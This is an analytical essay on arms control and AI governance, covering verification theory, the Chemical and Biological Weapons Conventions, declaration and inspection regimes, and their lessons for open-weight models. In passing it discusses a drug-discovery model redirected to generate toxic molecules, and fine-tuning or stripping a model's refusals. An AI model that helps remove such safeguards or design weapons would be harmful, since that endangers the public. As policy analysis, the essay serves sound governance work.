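If a model's weights are published, an inspector learns no secrets by examining it, since anyone can download it. Any secrets are in what a state adds, such as its own fine-tuned version, its data and the software around the model. Publishing the weights also makes any limit on possession unenforceable, since nobody can collect all the copies.

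The absence of an AI treaty is not in itself evidence for the theory. Semiconductors and high-performance computers are also classed as widely used and hard to separate into military and civilian uses, and no arms control treaty limits them. Vaynman and Volpe do not count such cases as evidence, because states had little to gain from restraining each other. The same may be true of AI if governments care more about staying ahead than about the shared danger.

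### How far to trust the theory

The evidence is weaker than the count of 29 episodes suggests. The scores are judgements of high or low, and Vaynman and Volpe class five episodes as neutral, including early rifles and hypersonic vehicles, because other factors could explain the outcome. Only five episodes fall in the dead zone. One of these produced a treaty, which Vaynman and Volpe count as support for their theory because states could not verify it. This is fair if the theory predicts that technologies in the dead zone will get bad treaties, but less fair if it predicts that they will get no treaties.

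A technology can also become easier to verify over time, as long-range rockets did. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their missile forces. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and for space flight, so the United States demanded inspections of both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in silos, and space rockets had grown larger and looked different from missiles. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the first SALT agreement followed in 1972.

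Coe and Vaynman attribute this success to better spy satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets themselves had become easier to tell apart. Both probably helped, but one case cannot show how much each contributed.

Politics can affect whether states agree to arms control, and how much inspection they accept, even when the technology stays the same. In her book *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from a change of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible. States that had relied on informal understandings may hedge with a lightly monitored agreement, and states that had expected deception may risk one with intensive inspections.

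The treaty on intermediate-range missiles also depended on a change of view about inspections. The first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, failed partly because the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, which neither side could safely accept. By 1987 Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. American negotiators had narrowed their demands to one production site, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

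### Could new tools make AI verifiable?

That sensor eased the disclosure problem without making the missiles any less secret. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose similar methods for large data centres. A state would declare which models it was training or running, and others would check the declaration without seeing the models, data or code. They describe six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own:

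1. Security features inside AI chips would record what the chips had done.
2. Devices that both sides had vetted would intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
3. Sensors such as power meters would help show whether the declared work accounted for all the computing.
4. Whistleblower programmes would encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors would interview staff.
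6. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden data centres and other violations.

The last three need little new technology, but their effectiveness is uncertain. The first three could reveal much more, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until researchers solve several open problems. One is how to prove, from the data passing between chips, that a data centre ran only the work it declared. Engineers would also have to design tamper-proof equipment that rival governments trust.

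If these tools worked, they could move the training of the largest models out of the dead zone. Training would still look the same whatever its purpose, but inspectors could check it without learning much else, as they can with nuclear plants. States could then verify, for instance, that a developer had tested a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing its weights.

The proposal covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so it would not cover someone who fine-tunes a published model on a few chips.

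## Banning a purpose instead of a substance: the general-purpose criterion

A law can forbid fine-tuning a published model for a harmful purpose, even though inspectors will rarely notice someone doing it on a few chips. The general-purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, similarly bans toxic chemicals based on their purpose, whether or not they are on a list.

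### The rule and its parts

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the Convention from The Hague. Under Article II, chemical weapons include munitions designed to release toxic chemicals and the equipment for using them. They also include the chemicals by themselves, so a state cannot escape the ban by storing the poison apart from the shells. The rule for chemicals has three elements:

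1. It applies to "toxic chemicals and their precursors". A toxic chemical is one that can kill people or animals, harm them permanently or incapacitate them for a time by acting on life processes. A precursor is an ingredient for making one.
2. All of these count as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention".
3. Even then, the exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

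Article II permits peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine. It also permits protection against toxic chemicals, military uses that do not rely on toxicity (rocket fuel, for instance), and law enforcement, including riot control.

Anyone can claim a peaceful intention, so the third element gives others something to check. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, an explainer from India's national authority for the Convention, calls it an objective element that protects against abuse of the intent element. A laboratory that says it tests antidotes can justify a small sample of nerve agent but not a warehouse full. Even a small sample is a weapon if its owner intends to kill someone with it.

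The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has an older version of the formula. Its Article I bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, protection or other peaceful purposes. Type and quantity are the main test, whereas the later treaty begins with intent. The 1972 convention has no exception for law enforcement and no lists. Article I doesn't mention use, but as Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* recounts, the member states declared in 1996 that using such agents violates the treaty.

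### Why the drafters did not rely on a list

Armies used chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide in the First World War, and industry now uses all three. A list of banned chemicals that included them would close factories, and one that omitted them would leave them legal as weapons. A list would also miss any chemical its drafters didn't know about. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that the Convention was meant to cover chemicals that no one had yet developed.

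Narrow wording had failed before. In 1899, governments at The Hague renounced projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gases. The German army released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, so German officials could argue that it had fired no such projectile.

The Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and open to inspection. A chemical can be a weapon without appearing on any of them.

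### Chlorine in Syria

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. It did not have to declare chlorine, which is on no schedule and is needed by waterworks. By 2014 OPCW investigators were reporting repeated chlorine attacks on Syrian villages. In January 2023 they concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma on 7 April 2018, killing 43 people.

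The general-purpose criterion treats chlorine as a chemical weapon when someone releases it to hurt people, and as an industrial chemical when a waterworks adds it to drinking water. The chlorine attacks were therefore clearly illegal, but the criterion's "types and quantities" element gave no warning of them, because a country that treats water for its cities can justify holding a great deal of chlorine. The purpose became clear only when the attacks took place, and investigators took nearly five years to say who was responsible for the one on Douma.

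### Poisons that were not on the list

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War. On 4 March 2018 attackers used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after contact with the same poison. The schedules did not include Novichoks at the time, but the general-purpose criterion already made the agent a banned weapon.

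The member states took longer to add Novichok agents to the schedules. They agreed to do so on 27 November 2019, according to UNIDIR's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), adopting by consensus one proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and another from Russia. The additions to Schedule 1, the most strictly controlled list, took effect on 7 June 2020.

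That August, two months after the update, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Masterson (2020), in *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds*, reports that the poison closely resembled the newly listed agents, but it was not on the list.

Navalny survived that attack and died in a Russian prison in February 2024. According to the Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026), laboratories found epibatidine in samples from his body. This toxin, found in South American frogs, is not on any schedule either. Russia denied the accusation. Meduza's *Russia formally rejects Navalny poisoning allegations* (2026) reports that Russia's representative argued the toxin was outside the OPCW's remit because toxins belong only under the biological treaty.

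The wording of Article II counts against Russia here because it covers toxic chemicals regardless of their origin. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, makes the same point in Meduza's *Why did Russia kill Navalny with a lethal frog toxin?* (2026). The Czech Republic (2026) told the OPCW's Executive Council that nobody had a plausible benign explanation for the presence of epibatidine. This is how the "types" part of the rule is supposed to work, since a rare poison in a prisoner's body, unlike a tank of chlorine, is itself evidence of purpose.

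### The law-enforcement exception

In October 2002 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian security forces pumped in an aerosol containing drugs that act on the central nervous system, then stormed the building. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the drugs.

Freeing hostages is law enforcement, which the Convention permits. Police may also use riot control agents such as tear gas, whose effects disappear soon after exposure. The Convention does not say whether the law enforcement exception extends to stronger drugs. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* says only that the criterion applies to them if they meet the definition of a toxic chemical. One can argue that, under the "types" element, these drugs don't suit law enforcement because nobody can control the dose in a crowded room, and an amount that makes one person unconscious may kill another.

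The member states took until December 2021 to settle part of the question. They voted, over Russia's opposition, that spraying these drugs as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement. A rule based on purpose therefore depends on how broadly governments read the permitted purposes. An AI rule would need exceptions for security testing and probably for police and intelligence work, and governments would argue over those too.

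### Forty thousand molecules

In 2022, researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals published a study in which they used a drug-discovery model to generate toxic molecules. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the model produced 40,000 in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new substances.

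Nobody made or tested the new molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational drug design, concludes that the study showed how easily people can redirect such a model, but not that the molecules it generated were toxic. Vijay Pande, who runs a large life-sciences investment fund, dismissed the result, arguing that toxic molecules are easy to find. In a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025), Blum replies that a chemical weapon needs exceedingly high toxicity and suitable physical properties, and that states produced fewer than ten agents in significant quantities during the Cold War.

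Blum's reply is right about weapons, but it also makes the 40,000 figure less alarming, since most of the molecules would presumably fail for the same reasons. The study is still good evidence that lists lag behind invention. Governments took 20 months after Salisbury to agree on a few additions, while the model generated thousands of candidates overnight. The general-purpose criterion would already ban any of them made as a weapon.

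The OPCW's scientific advisers recommended in 2018 that the organisation keep assessing AI, and in 2023 that it monitor AI-assisted chemistry closely. A working group of 15 experts then studied AI throughout 2025. Its report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that thousands of possible chemicals related to known agents may be about as lethal but fall outside current controls. It suggests that the OPCW use AI to look for such gaps, including ways of making known agents from unlisted ingredients. None of its 16 recommendations would change the definition of a chemical weapon. The group worries that inspectors might not recognise a new agent, which is a separate problem from whether the agent is legal.

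### The rule applied to model weights

A similar rule for AI might forbid anyone to make, adapt, hold or share a model for the purpose of causing certain serious harms. It would cover GLM-5.3 and any later model. It would also bind people who never dealt with the developer, and it would not require anyone to collect the copies already in circulation.

Because the rule would depend on purpose, it would apply to weak and strong models alike and need no capability threshold. This is an advantage because thresholds go out of date. If a law covers only models above a certain size or test score, governments must revise it whenever smaller models improve or programmers write a better harness.

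Parts of this rule already exist. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids states from helping anyone, in any way, to do what it prohibits, and requires them to extend its prohibitions to individuals and companies. Kiribati, for example, copied the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon into its own statute. Someone who fine-tunes a model to help make a nerve agent may therefore already be committing a crime in many countries, although the treaty's drafters were not thinking of AI.

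The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention is a precedent for software. Article 6 requires members to make it a crime to produce or distribute a program designed or adapted primarily for breaking into or damaging computer systems, if the person intends that use. It exempts authorised testing. In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that, under the German version, a program is not illegal merely because a criminal could use it.

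Under the chemical rule, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose, whereas under the cybercrime convention a program is lawful unless prosecutors show a criminal purpose. The cybercrime approach suits open-weight models better, because millions of people use them for ordinary work and could not reasonably be asked to justify each copy.

Neither approach would stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model for ordinary commercial reasons. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro for people to use, much as a chemical company sells chlorine. A ban on harmful purposes applies to the customer who misuses the product, so any duty to test a model before release has to come from another law.

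### What could replace "types and quantities"

A chemical's type and quantity are evidence of what its owner wants it for, but a model's weights provide much less evidence of purpose. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* points out that a single biological model can help design a medical treatment or be misused to make a virus more dangerous. The cybercrime convention lets a country require that a person hold several hacking tools before possession becomes a crime, but the number of copies of a model a person holds would be little evidence of what they intend to do with it.

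Fine-tuning data is the nearest equivalent to type. Training a model on a large collection of working cyberattacks calls for an explanation, but security companies collect the same material to train defensive systems, and drug companies hold toxicity data to avoid harming patients. The data would be stronger evidence of a harmful purpose if it concerned a specific target, such as a power company's control systems, and the person training the model had no connection with that company.

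For AI models, volume of use is the nearest equivalent to the quantity of a chemical. Thousands of automated attempts to enter other people's networks are hard to explain as research. Volume is a much weaker measure when the concern is chemical or biological weapons. A larger stock of poison can usually kill more people, but someone seeking help with such a weapon might need only a few good answers from a model.

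Removed safeguards are probably the least reliable sign of a banned purpose, although they look suspicious. A defender who needs malicious code analysed, as Hugging Face did, might also remove a model's refusals, and some users weaken them by accident. Removal might support a case that already has other evidence, but it should not be an offence by itself.

The OPCW's advisers have proposed their own signs of AI misuse:

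- acquiring or making toxic chemicals without a legitimate context
- unusual patterns of requests on chemical design platforms
- anonymous access for sensitive requests
- rapid development of new precursors

Companies that host a model can look for odd requests and anonymous access. But if people run an open-weight model on their own computers, nobody else sees their requests, and acquiring chemicals is the sign most likely to remain visible. The objective element is therefore weaker for model weights than for chemicals, and prosecutors would have to rely mostly on evidence outside the model, such as messages, purchases and chosen targets.

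### Does the rule come too late?

Critics can fairly object that courts learn a person's purpose only after an attack, when punishment cannot help the victims. The chlorine attacks in Syria are an example. The threat of prison may also do little to deter someone planning mass murder.

A purpose ban covers preparation as well as use, so police can intervene before an attack. Japanese police found traces of sarin near Aum Shinrikyo's compound in late 1994, but Japan had no law specifically against making sarin until April 1995, weeks after the cult's attack on the Tokyo underground. Such a law would have given the police grounds to act earlier, although they might still have hesitated to raid a religious group.

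The general-purpose criterion works only if someone looks for violations. Chemical plots at least leave physical traces, but governments have to pay people to find them. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

Enforcement is harder still when the offender is a state. The OPCW confirmed that attackers had used Novichok in 2018 and 2020, but did not formally find Russia in violation. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, but according to Meduza, none ever has. Blum doubts that an inspection would help in the epibatidine case, because an ordinary laboratory could have made the toxin and cleaned up before inspectors arrived.

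For AI, the reply is most convincing when the model is one step in a longer plot, such as making a chemical weapon, because police then have time to intervene. A purpose ban can also reach people who advertise their intentions. If someone promotes an uploaded model as a tool for attacking hospitals, prosecutors have evidence of purpose before anyone uses it, and the hosting site has a clear reason to remove it. But a person who downloads an ordinary model and uses it against a network the same evening, from a country that will not prosecute, may leave the authorities no time to stop the attack.

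## Lists, declarations and inspections for an industry that is everywhere

The ban on making chemicals into weapons applies to every chemical plant in the world, and nearly all of those plants make ordinary products. The OPCW cannot watch them all, so it relies on states to declare what their industries make and sends inspectors to a small share of the plants. The three schedules and a set of tonnage thresholds determine which plants must be declared and which are open to inspection.

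### The schedules and the catch-all class

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Chemicals* sets criteria for each schedule based on both danger and commercial use. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons, or easily could be, and have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk, as poisons or as ingredients for weapons, and that industry does not make in large quantities. Schedule 3 covers former weapons and ingredients for weapons that industry may make in large quantities.

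| Class | Examples | Declare a plant above (per year) | Inspectors may visit above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Any amount, except in research laboratories making under 100 g | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Ingredients of textile dyes and flame retardants | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
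| Other chemical production facilities | Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The last row is a catch-all for plants that make unlisted organic chemicals (broadly, compounds of carbon), except those that make only hydrocarbons or explosives. The chemicals may be harmless, but inspectors are interested in the equipment because a versatile plant could switch to making something else. The threshold is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine because well-known chemical weapons contain these elements.

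The schedules also restrict trade. Rautenbach and Kumar explain in *Chemical Weapons Convention* that a state may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member, after 30 days' notice to the OPCW, and that the recipient may not pass them on. No state may hold more than a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Schedule 2 chemicals may also go only to members, while a Schedule 3 export to a non-member requires a certificate naming the final users. Only four states remain outside the Convention, so these rules block little trade today, but they mattered a good deal when governments were deciding whether to join.

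### An imaginary plant

Suppose a British company makes 500 tonnes a year of an unlisted organic chemical used in glue. The company must declare this production because it exceeds 200 tonnes. It reports the previous year's production to the UK National Authority (UKNA), an office in the energy ministry. The UKNA has until the end of March to send the national declaration to the OPCW. The OPCW learns where the plant is, what broad group of products it makes and roughly how much, but not how it makes them.

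An inspector will probably not visit the company in any given year. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) records three inspections in 2025, when 66 British organisations declared this kind of production. There were 16 inspections between 2021 and 2025, or about one per declarer every 22 years. This estimate is rough because some declarers run several sites and others make too little to qualify for an inspection.

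The OPCW uses an algorithm to choose which plants to inspect. The algorithm takes into account the risk suggested by the declared data and the date of any earlier inspection, according to UKNA's guide for businesses, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Under the treaty, no state has to accept more than 20 inspections a year at Schedule 3 and catch-all plants combined, even if it has hundreds of them.

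If the algorithm picks the glue plant, the company gets at least five days' notice. Two to four inspectors then have up to 24 hours on site. They check the declared figures against the previous year's records and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They can ask to see control rooms, laboratories, warehouses and waste treatment areas. They can also ask to see the first-aid room, presumably because its medicines may show what the staff handle. Occasionally they have samples analysed.

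Plants that handle listed chemicals face stricter inspections. At a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors give 48 hours' notice and may stay for 96 hours. They also compare the amount of a chemical that the plant bought or made with the amount it used, sold, stored or threw away, a calculation called a mass balance. A shortfall may mean that someone diverted some of the chemical.

### Trade secrets and the industry's support

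A company can protect its secrets through what the treaty calls managed access. For example, the company may cover equipment, log off computers or let inspectors choose a few files at random instead of reading everything. British officials check that the inspectors have erased their hard drives and take no documents away without the company's consent. The company must still show that it is complying. If it hides so much that inspectors cannot rule out a violation, they record an "uncertainty". Other governments will notice this, and it can lead to prosecution in Britain.

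Rules like these helped to win over the industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented American producers, advised the negotiators, and companies opened their plants for trial inspections before the treaty was finished. In 1997 the association lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty. Chemical companies did not want the public to connect them with poison gas, and they also wanted to protect their sales. If the United States had stayed out, other countries would eventually have stopped trading Schedule 2 chemicals with it, and the association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in sales.

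### How much the system covers

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). They covered 11 Schedule 1 facilities, 49 Schedule 2 plants, 10 Schedule 3 plants and 130 plants in the catch-all class. The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026 and plans 241 for 2027, which would restore the pre-pandemic level. The Director-General warned that rising costs and poor security might keep it from completing the 2026 programme.

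By the mid-2010s, states had declared more than 4,000 plants in the catch-all class. If the number is still similar, 130 inspections a year cover about 3% of them. At that rate, a false declaration is risky over decades, but a state planning a short burst of production might accept the risk.

Many declarations arrive late. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 72 states that met the deadline of 31 March 2026, of which 66 declared activities and 6 reported that they had none. The Convention has 193 members, but many of the others have little chemical industry. The figures for 2024 are a fairer test because they now include the late declarations. Ninety states have declared relevant activities for that year, and 21 of them missed the deadline, including Kuwait, which was a year late.

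When one state exports a listed chemical to another, both report it and the OPCW compares the two reports, which do not always agree. Rautenbach and Kumar describe these mismatches as a long-standing problem with mostly mundane causes, such as clerical errors, different ways of counting mixtures, and shipments that leave in December and arrive in January. With so many innocent mismatches, a real diversion would be harder to spot.

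### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only declared sites, but any member state can demand a challenge inspection, which can also cover undeclared ones. The accused state has no right to refuse. It gets 12 hours' notice, and the inspection may last up to 84 hours. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block a request only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

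Governments rarely explain why they did not do something, so the reasons why none has ever requested one are partly guesswork, but several are plausible:

- The accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site.
- The accused can keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they land in the country, and might use the time to clean up.
- If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim that they have cleared it.
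- The accused can demand an inspection in return.

The first and last of these reasons reflect the problem Coe and Vaynman identified: thorough inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. After 29 years without a request, the first would also be a diplomatic event in its own right, which makes every government more reluctant to make it.

States have used milder procedures instead. After allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, governments questioned one another through the Convention's consultation process. The Director-General told members in March 2026 that the OPCW's staff could not act on their own initiative in such a case. The OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026) notes that the staff still train for challenge inspections. The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, but nobody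 can measure that effect.

### Syria's missing weapons

Syria's declaration is the worst known failure. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, Bashar al-Assad's government reported chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026). From 2014 onwards, the OPCW could not confirm that the declaration was accurate or complete. It identified 26 outstanding issues, some involving large quantities of chemical agents and munitions, and had resolved only seven by March 2026. More than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme.

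Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of the type Syrian forces used in the 2013 sarin attack near Damascus. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that by June the government had assisted 32 OPCW visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. In July OPCW members restored the voting rights they had suspended in 2021, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Syria added 42 of the bombs to its declaration and destroyed them in August. Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026) reports that inspectors identified suspected weapons equipment in early November, so the search is not over.

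Even a cooperative government can lose track of such things. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, which former officials had told them about in August 2025, but the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

The false declaration was still useful because it gave inspectors something to check, and within about a year they knew that it was inconsistent. But they found the missing weapons more than a decade later, and only because a new government gave them access, documents and witnesses. Similarly, in 2011 the authorities that replaced Muammar Gaddafi in Libya declared mustard gas shells that his government had hidden. Both stockpiles were military, so inspectors would not have found them by visiting commercial factories.

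### The Australia Group

Inspectors check what a country has declared, whereas export controls aim to keep it from buying what it needs for a weapon. In 1984 United Nations investigators confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran, and it emerged that Iraq had bought much of the material through ordinary trade. Exporting countries had different rules, so a buyer refused by one could try another. In 1985 Australia brought these countries together to agree on common export control lists. The resulting Australia Group now includes 42 countries and the European Union.

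The group has no treaty, inspectors or penalties. Its members agree on lists of precursors, equipment and biological agents, and each requires licences for them under its own law. Members tell one another when they refuse a licence, and another member is supposed to consult the one that refused before approving essentially the same sale. The lists include some precursors that are not on the Convention's schedules, and the group can change its lists faster than the Convention's members can amend the schedules.

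China and Russia are not members of the Australia Group, although China has a huge chemical industry. Iran and some other countries object that the group restricts trade that parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention promised to keep open. The group's export controls have probably made chemical weapons programmes slower and more expensive, but they did not stop Syria's programme.

The arrangement works because a buyer needs a physical delivery, and often several. Getting an open-weight model takes a single download that nobody has to approve. Coordinated refusals could still apply to closed models and to the hardware that runs large models.

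### Who could declare AI models

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies five international security agreements, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, and concludes that an AI agreement would probably need effective verification as its foundation. But someone has to make a declaration before anyone can verify it, and for AI there are four candidates for that role.

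| Who | What they could declare | What the declaration would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of large models | Big training runs, safety tests and plans to publish weights | Later changes by other people |
| Hosting platforms | The models they carry, download counts and removals | Copies that people share privately or on other sites |
| Cloud providers | Customers who rent enough computing to train or run large models | Anyone who owns the hardware |
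| Large operators | The models they run for many users, and the services they offer | People who run a model for themselves |

The United States briefly had a scheme of this kind. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their training runs, safety tests and who held the weights. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

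Existing laws place duties mainly on developers. The table compares the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main threshold** | Training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | Training took more than 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties need annual revenue above $500 million as well | Similar to California's |
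| **What developers must report** | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold; test the model and reduce its risks | Publish a report with each new model; large companies also publish a safety framework | Register with a state office and publish a safety framework |
| **Serious incidents** | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
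| **Open weights** | Exempt from some paperwork, but not if the model poses systemic risk | No exemption | No exemption |

None of the three lets a developer avoid its main safety duties by publishing the weights of a model above the threshold. But some of the duties are less effective once the weights are public. For example, a developer may never hear about an incident on servers it doesn't run, and so couldn't report it.

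The European law comes closest to the chemical system. The Commission keeps a list of models with systemic risk, and since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model and evaluate it. California and New York mostly rely on what companies publish and report, backed by fines. None of the three requires a hosting platform to declare which models people download from it.

Regulators would also have far fewer sites to inspect. Perhaps a few dozen organisations train models of this size, so an inspectorate with a fraction of the OPCW's staff could visit each one every year. Getting access would be difficult, because many of these organisations are in China or the United States, and neither country has agreed to international inspections of them.

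### A plant stays put and a copy does not

A plant that makes 200 tonnes of a chemical needs tanks, pipes, staff and deliveries, and it will be in the same place next year. Training a leading model is similar, since it usually occupies a large data centre for months. Serving a model to millions of people also takes equipment that is hard to hide. Computing thresholds are therefore a reasonable equivalent to tonnage thresholds, at least for these two activities.

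The published weights have no equivalent. Even a model with three trillion weights fits on one large hard drive, and its owner can copy it overnight. The mass balance also fails, because copying a model leaves the original where it was, whereas diverting a tonne of a listed chemical should leave the plant's records a tonne short. A customs officer would find no matching import either. An authority could require everyone who holds a copy to register it, but honest users would bear nearly all the burden and nobody could check whether the register was complete.

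The chemical system has a similar gap. Its thresholds exclude small quantities of unlisted chemicals, and the amount of Novichok or epibatidine that can kill one person is far below any of them. Governments tolerate the gap partly because a small quantity of poison usually does limited harm. A single copy of a model, however, has all the abilities of the original. Its owner still needs computers to use it heavily, so declarations by cloud providers might expose a large cyberattack campaign if the attacker rents the machines and the provider monitors their use. The declarations would be much less likely to expose someone who wants a few answers about a pathogen.

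The same gap exists for fine-tuning. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Someone who trains Kimi K3.1 Pro to stop refusing harmful requests would use a tiny fraction of that amount. A much lower threshold would cover thousands of hobbyists and companies with harmless projects, and anyone planning to cause harm would probably still not file.

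That leaves the period before release, when the developer still has the only copies. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires states to declare the coming year's planned work with Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals at least 60 days before the year begins, and with Schedule 1 chemicals at least 90 days before. A similar rule for AI could require a developer to declare that it intends to publish a model's weights, then wait while an outside body tests the model.

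California's law lets a developer publish its report on the same day as the model, so it creates no such interval. The European two-week period starts when a model meets the computing threshold or the developer learns that it will, which can be well before release. The Commission may therefore know about a model while its developer can still change it, but the developer does not have to wait for the Commission's approval.

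## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and has 189 members, bans a whole class of weapon but does not require any member to open its laboratories to inspection. Inspectors can visit ordinary chemical factories, but no treaty gives them the same right to visit vaccine plants.

Members of the convention promise never to develop, make, stockpile or acquire biological agents that have no peaceful justification, or weapons designed to deliver them. They also promise to destroy any they already have, not to help anyone else get them, and to enforce the ban at home. They are supposed to share biological knowledge and technology for peaceful use, which many developing countries regard as what they get in return for accepting the ban.

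A state that suspects another of violating the treaty can call for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Cuba called a formal consultation in 1997, accusing the United States of spreading a crop pest, and Russia called one in 2022 over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Neither consultation resolved the dispute. Russia then made the first complaint to the Security Council under the treaty, and only China voted with Russia.

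The treaty's support unit in Geneva has about four staff, compared with roughly 500 at the OPCW. Members exchange yearly reports, but the treaty does not require them to. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, calls the convention essentially "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

### Why negotiators accepted so little

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and committed the United States to disposing of its stocks, without waiting for a treaty. American scientists had worked on the weapons since the Second World War, and their trials suggested that some would work, but Nixon's advisers saw little use for them. The weapons act slowly, their effects depend on the weather, and a country with nuclear weapons did not need another way to deter an attack. A cheap weapon of mass destruction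 would also help poorer states more than the United States, so the United States stood to gain if everyone gave it up.

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968 but conceded that verification was not technically possible at the time. An early British draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks, but the United States and the Soviet Union left this provision out of the text they agreed in 1971.

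Western negotiators thought a country would gain little by cheating on the ban. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement like that needs almost no monitoring. The negotiators were right about American interests, but Soviet leaders thought biological weapons were worth having.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and became one of its three depositaries, with Britain and the United States. At about the same time, it began greatly expanding its biological weapons programme. Much of the new work took place inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products. Former officials estimated that the programme employed around 60,000 people in the late 1980s, across Biopreparat, the armed forces and several ministries. Its staff studied anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases, and kept factories ready to produce weapons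 if war came.

Biopreparat's cover worked because much of it was true. Its institutes did real medical research, and a visitor would have seen equipment that any vaccine maker might own. Many employees knew only their own part of the work.

The first public sign of the programme came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and the dispute went on for more than a decade. In 1992 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson visited the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

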